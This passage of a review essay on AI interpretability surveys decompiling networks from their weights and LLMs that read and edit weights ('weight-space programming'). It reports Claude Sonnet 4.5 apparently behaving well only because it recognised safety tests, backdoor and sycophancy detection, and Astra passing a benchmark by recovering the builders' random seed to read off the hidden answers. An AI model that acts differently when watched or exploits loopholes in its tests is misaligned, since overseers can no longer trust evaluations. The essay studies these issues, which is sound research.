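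In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the goal itself is mistaken. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Meteorologists do not track molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model's terabytes of weights do, the model could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

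Size is a good reason to doubt that one paragraph could explain a whole model, but engineers don't understand large programs that way either. They understand one module at a time and look up the rest. A complete account of a network could be very long and still be useful if the network could be divided into modules, and experiments would have to show whether it can. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. The two routes for 36 + 59 explain the correct answer, 95, but did not predict the incorrect answer, 91, and a safety engineer might care most about errors like that.

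Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past failures. One popular technique highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a classifier, but in a 2020 test its output barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the units behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well when the question format changed slightly. These failures are real, but the bracket experiment, which came out six months after the essay, succeeded where the earlier work had not, though in a much smaller network.

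Some researchers would prefer to start from patterns of activity across many units. They look for a pattern that accompanies honesty, for example, and then strengthen or weaken it. This can be a practical way to control a model, but it needs the right high-level variables, just as Marr's approach did. Meteorologists can rely on temperature because physicists know how it relates to molecules, but a pattern that usually accompanies honesty may represent something else, such as a formal tone. The control would then fail whenever honesty and a formal tone did not occur together.

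Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse engineering for more practical reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, recommends choosing a concrete task connected to safety and measuring progress on it. Much of the team's work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders, which, like Anthropic's replacement models, break activations down into features. The team judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations with few features, but later decided that it had learned little from this. It also predicted that detectors built from such features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

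Its main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no bad behaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

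A clear task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, as the team says, but it can also hide what they have missed. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging these tools by whether a chosen measure improves. In the Claude example, a rate of 8% is more informative than 0%, but unless researchers know how the model recognises tests, they can't be sure that subtracting one direction removed all of that recognition. A commenter on the team's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team does not call ambitious work useless or say that it should stop. The interviewer Robert Wiblin went further when he introduced Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

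Other researchers want to use Marr's levels to combine approaches. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that each level seems to have an easy answer, such as that the model's goal is to predict the next token, but that nobody can use these answers to predict what a model will be able to do. In 2024 Zhonghao He and colleagues proposed studying networks at all three levels, with different tools for each. That same year, Martina Vilas and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers could learn from how cognitive neuroscientists dealt with similar criticisms. In 2025 Alexander Ku and colleagues listed methods from cognitive science that suit each level.

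Even a simple top-level description sometimes leads to a useful prediction. If a model's basic task is to predict likely text, it should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even on a task where likelihood is irrelevant. In 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A researcher who looked only at circuits might never have thought to compare likely and unlikely messages.

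Working at several levels also helps explain the addition results. A model trained to predict text benefits from adding wherever the text implicitly involves a sum, so it makes sense that the feature for 6 and 9 responds to journal citations. But these proposals don't specify how much weight to give a finding at one level when studying another, and knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it adds.

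## Can AI systems now read what a network does from its weights?

Explaining one small circuit can take a researcher a day, so several groups have tried giving the job to language models. The models are easiest to test on networks whose program is already known.

### Programs compiled into weights

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. This one-line RASP program works out what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

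`share = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), tokens == "x")`

The last part is 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere. For each position, `select` picks that position and all earlier ones, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | x |
| Is it x? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

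Two years later David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place in the activations. For the program above, the first layer's MLP writes a 1 if the token is x. In the second layer, attention gives the current and earlier positions equal scores and later positions a far lower one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. At position 4, each of the four positions gets a share of a quarter, so the result is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.75.

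Tracr can produce any number of programs paired with their weights, and these pairs can be used to train a decompiler. In 2024 Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a transformer on such pairs to translate the weights back into RASP. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs computed the same function as the original program.

These were ideal conditions for decompilation, because all the weights came from one compiler with fixed conventions and each variable had its own place. Learned weights lack both the fixed conventions and the separate place for each variable.

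### Training a model to read weights

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asks why researchers don't simply train one model to interpret another's weights, since a network's weights and architecture together fully determine what it does. Most earlier work of this kind predicted simpler facts, such as a network's accuracy or training settings.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion weights, to predict a tiny transformer's output for a given input from the transformer's weights. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights and assigned each four-token sequence to one of ten classes. The language model saw a different transformer at every training step, so it couldn't memorise the outputs and had to learn how to compute them from the weights.

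In a preliminary test on weighted sums, the language model's accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 training steps and then quickly rose to about 92%, another case of grokking. But when Kabra and colleagues asked it to simulate a whole MLP in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45%. The language model had learned to ignore the weights and use the MLP's input, which was enough to get 45.1% of the answers right because a transformer adds an MLP's output to that input.

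They solved this by splitting the calculation into five steps, one for each multiplication by a table of weights. The language model did the multiplications, and ordinary code did everything in between, such as applying each unit's function. This combination gave the right output 99% of the time for transformers that the language model had never seen. The language model could read the weights, but it could not learn to chain the operations in a single pass.

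Kabra and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about a transformer's weights, such as whether the transformer has dead units. They chose this over simulating the transformer because a simulation only reproduces, without explaining, outputs that anyone with the weights can get faster by running it. They then tested the model on transformers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that forces a chosen answer whenever a trigger token appears. None of the model's training examples had a backdoor. Given a transformer with a backdoor and one without, the model rated the one with the backdoor as more suspicious about 81% of the time. The best statistical detector in the comparison did about as well or better on two of the four kinds of backdoor, but no better than chance on the other two.

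The 81% fell to 73% when training started from the model that had learned to simulate networks, so learning to calculate a network's outputs was poor preparation for describing it. Kabra and colleagues also say their model detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than the mechanism itself.

### Weight-space programming

Models can do a good deal without any such training. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that they had given GPT-6 Astra the weights of neural networks and asked it in plain English to explain, repair or write them. They call this weight-space programming.

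| Task | Help allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the video game a network plays | None | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Name the language of a small text model and find its copying heads | Python | Right for all 3 models |
| Repair a controller whose car stalls on a ramp | A recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play simple video games | The games' rules and source code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps on 3 games |
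| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of the same size |
| Pick the sycophantic model from a pair | Python | 0 of 4 right |
| The same | Python and the models' attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs right |
| Improve a language model at mathematics | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

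Copying heads are the parts of attention that copy a word from earlier in the text, as in the Aunt Sally example. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests. Astra could not detect sycophancy from the weights alone.

Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that these results come from quite different activities. Astra read raw numbers without tools in only three of the experiments, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Whenever the task involved a real language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would. Using tools is fine if the goal is only to explain a network, but success with them isn't evidence that a model can understand a network by looking at its numbers.

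Some of the networks were also easy to read. In the video game task, each input was a labelled square on a grid, with separate labels for the player and for moving objects. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to map the squares with large weights. In one map, the player's squares form a line along the bottom, like the paddle in Breakout. Goedecke thinks most people could identify at least three of the four games from such maps.

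Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that when Astra wrote a network from scratch, it first designed a program, such as one that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and then turned it into weights. Tracr does the second step for a program it is given. Neither step requires understanding weights that came from training. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and found that both this network and Astra's Go player resembled hand-crafted designs from before deep learning.

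In the mathematics task, the language model failed mainly because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra found a direction in the activations that accompanied the repetition and changed 0.016% of the weights to counteract it. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known technique in which researchers push activations along a chosen direction. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, did the same job with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights. Astra did what a capable researcher might have done, and it had to find the fault first. The same approach didn't help a model that rarely repeated itself.

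### How much was reading, and how much was memory?

Most of these results were based on one to four attempts. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks and with grading rules written in advance. Kundu included ten untrained networks as a control, and Claude correctly identified all ten.

Claude named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. The networks took their inputs from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which aren't arranged like a picture of the game. Claude found the bytes with unusually large weights and compared them with published lists of what each byte stores, such as byte 99 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude also found the important bytes but remembered no list that matched them, and it got the game wrong every time. Kundu describes finding the bytes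 as reading and naming them as recall.

Another experiment used networks trained on four simple control problems. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs so that all four networks had 8 inputs and 4 outputs, which is also the shape of a well-known benchmark, Lunar Lander. Claude answered "Lunar Lander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When the shape was 10 inputs and 5 outputs, it wrongly named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs were unused and answered correctly. A person would count one of these seven as reading the network. Claude reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs.

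Claude did better at finding copying heads. Given Python and the middle layers of small text models, it included the right head in its answer in all 15 attempts. This is good evidence that a language model can find a mechanism in learned weights. However, Claude was looking for a familiar mechanism with a method interpretability researchers published in 2021. When asked to name the language the models were trained on, it said English all 15 times, although two of the three models had learned Python code and Japanese in Roman letters.

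Unlike Astra, Claude picked the sycophantic model from the weights in all six attempts. Kundu had supplied the vocabulary and the table that turns tokens into activations, so Claude could calculate which model was more likely to copy answer letters such as A and B. There were only three pairs of models, though, and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

Claude's repairs usually replaced the learned mechanism instead of mending it. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, but the trained network always pushed right. Claude diagnosed this correctly, then made one unit compute tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity. This value is close to 1 when the car moves right and close to −1 when it moves left, and Claude used it to make the network always push in the direction the car was already moving. The car then reached the top in at least 99.9% of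 episodes. In four of the five attempts, Claude disconnected nearly all the trained units.

Kundu also repeated the mathematics task, and the language model's score rose from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Astra had changed two layers in the middle of the network, but Claude changed only the last stage, where the network chooses its next token. Two different edits can therefore fix the same fault, so a successful edit does not by itself identify the mechanism behind the fault.

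### What the numbers can't name

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a way to separate reading a network's weights from recalling the standard class order. The test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles, and outputs 2 to 7 are animals. Ahmed reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This renumbered the network's classes without changing its accuracy.

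Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights as text and no tools. It correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, which it could only have learned from the numbers. But it then interpreted the outputs by the standard order:

| Output | What it stands for | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

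Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. Its interpretations did not account for the possibility that someone might have changed the order. This was a single run, and Claude had to work through about 125,000 numbers without a calculator, so a model with tools might do better.

The weights determine exactly how strongly output 4 responds to any picture, but they don't contain the word "automobile", which comes from the labels on the training photographs. Someone can find out what output 4 stands for by running the network on photographs of cars and seeing which output rises, or by working out from the weights what sort of picture raises output 4 and recognising it as a car. Both methods require knowledge of what cars look like, which has to come from outside the network. Similarly, the adder's output 1101 can mean 13 or −3, and deciding which requires knowledge from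 outside the adder.

Claude made a similar mistake with a network that sorts satellite images into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but it had taken the network for an animal classifier, so it concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it stood for trees. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, and wrote that this was partly because the dataset is so common.

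### A benchmark of small networks

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested Astra much more widely in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Their benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks in which a model must build, change or analyse a small network. Astra could write and run its own analysis programs, but it could not train anything or run a network more than 50 times. It attempted most tasks on several different networks.

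Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored attempts, or 83%. Its success depended strongly on what determined the right answer.

| What determines the right answer | Attempts passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a statistical model given in the task | 256 of 271 | 94% |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 | 69% |

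Astra also passed all 478 attempts on networks with constructed weights. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on networks with learned weights. In the other two, Astra had to write a photo classifier from only the class names. In 228 of the failures, the answer depended on unseen data.

These two difficulties are hard to separate, because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used learned weights. But on learned weights, Astra failed 31% of attempts when the answer depended on unseen data and 6% when it did not, so the unseen data seems to account for most of the difficulty. The scoring leaves out 149 failed attempts for which nobody had demonstrated a solution within the rules. Counting them would lower the pass rate to 76%.

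### Ten trillion steps without running the network

One task on constructed weights shows how much a model can infer from weights alone. The network has 23 units and about 650 numbers, and it takes no input. Its four outputs go through long cycles, and Astra had to give the exact length of each.

The network contains six counters. A counter can be made from two units that replace negative totals with zero. Suppose a counter cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and n is the current count. The first unit computes n + 1, the second computes n − 2, and the new count is the first unit's output minus four times the second's. The second unit outputs 0 until n reaches 3, when it outputs 1 and the new count becomes 4 − 4 = 0. Because the second unit switches on only when the count restarts, it can also drive another counter, like a carry in an adder.

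Other units respond when two counters reach certain values at the same step. Suppose one counter signals at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and the other at steps 3, 9, 15, 21, and so on. The signals coincide at steps 9, 21 and 33, or once every 12 steps, which is the lowest common multiple of 4 and 6. If the second counter signaled at steps 0, 6 and 12 instead, they would never coincide, because one would signal on odd steps and the other on even ones. The Chinese remainder theorem covers the general case. Signals that repeat every m and n steps can coincide only if the difference between their starting points is divisible by the greatest common divisor of m and n, and the interval between coincidences is then the lowest common multiple of m and n.

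In one network, two such signals repeat every 152 and 428 steps. The greatest common divisor of these numbers is 4, so the signals coincide every 152 × 428 ÷ 4 = 16,264 steps. Each coincidence moves a chain of four more counters, which divide by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps.

A single run of the network showed only 1,024 steps, so someone who could only watch the outputs could not have found this number. Astra gave all four cycle lengths correctly in all 20 attempts without running a network. It first had to find the counters in the weights, and the builders can shuffle and rescale the network's units to hide the design. This is as clear a case of recovering a high-level description from a mechanism as the engineers' discovery of a multiplier among the gates of c6288. But in both cases a designer had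 built the mechanism from familiar parts.

### Where learned weights cause trouble

Astra sometimes completed tasks without the data because the network's file contained traces of it. In one task, a photo classifier had to keep working after someone deleted several of the 12 colour values in every small block of each photograph. Astra had no photographs, so it needed another way to estimate the missing values from the rest.

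The classifier's first layer has 96 filters, each of which computes a different weighted sum of the 12 colour values. The file also stores how much each filter's output varied over the training photographs. For a simpler example, suppose that colour values x and y each have a variance of 1, and that x + y has a variance of 3.6. The variance of a sum is the two separate variances plus twice the covariance, so the covariance is 0.8. If y is missing, the best estimate of y is 0.8 times x, with both measured from their averages. The 12 colour values have 78 unknown variances and covariances, and the 96 filters provide more than enough equations to find them. Astra solved the equations, wrote the estimates into the first layer, and passed 49 of 50 attempts.

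In other tasks it relied on a false assumption without checking it. For example, it had to turn a classifier of 20 cat and dog breeds into one with ten classes, each combining two similar breeds. In all ten attempts, it gave each new class the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and none passed. Suppose a photograph scores 8 for its own breed and 2 for the similar one. With averaged weights, the combined class scores only 5, so the classifier would choose another class that scored 6.

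A better rule takes the larger of the two breeds' weights for each feature. Since the features are never negative, the new class scores at least as high as the higher-scoring of the two breeds, apart from small differences in the offsets. This rule works for eight of the ten networks. When Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani told Astra that the features are never negative, it found the rule itself and passed eight attempts. Astra could have worked out this fact from the network's structure, so the missing photographs do not fully explain its failure.

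In another task, which resembled Ahmed's test, Astra had to name the shuffled outputs of a classifier of 12 breeds. It passed only 2 of 12 attempts when it knew at most three of the names in advance. It compared the outputs' weights to see which breeds were similar, but this doesn't reveal which of two similar breeds is which.

In an early version of the same task, Astra had passed four of five attempts by a different method. It worked out the starting point of the random number generator that the builders had used, recreated the network's initial weights and read off the hidden answers. After the builders closed this loophole, it passed none of five. Without the record of Astra's programs, the four correct answers could have been mistaken for successful interpretation.

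### The next model

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also gave 30 of the hardest problems to seven other models. Astra had solved 43% of them, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 97%. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 76%, and none of the three models with openly available weights solved more than 20%.

All five commercial models solved all nine problems with constructed weights. The models differed most on 15 problems that depended on unseen photographs. Astra solved one of these, Claude Fable 5.2 solved eight, and Astra 6.2 solved 14.

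Part of the jump comes from how the 30 problems were selected. Astra had done especially badly on them, and it did not get a second try. It had passed 59% of all its scored attempts at the same ten tasks. Even so, Astra 6.2 solved 16 of the 17 problems that Astra had failed, which is hard to explain by luck.

This also changes how to interpret the earlier failures, because Astra 6.2 had the same weights and instructions, and no photographs either. The information it needed must therefore have been in the files or in its own general knowledge. But most WEBench tasks check whether a rewritten network behaves correctly, and a model can pass them without being able to identify the algorithm the original had learned. The networks were also small. The largest one with learned weights had about 400,000, and none was a language model.
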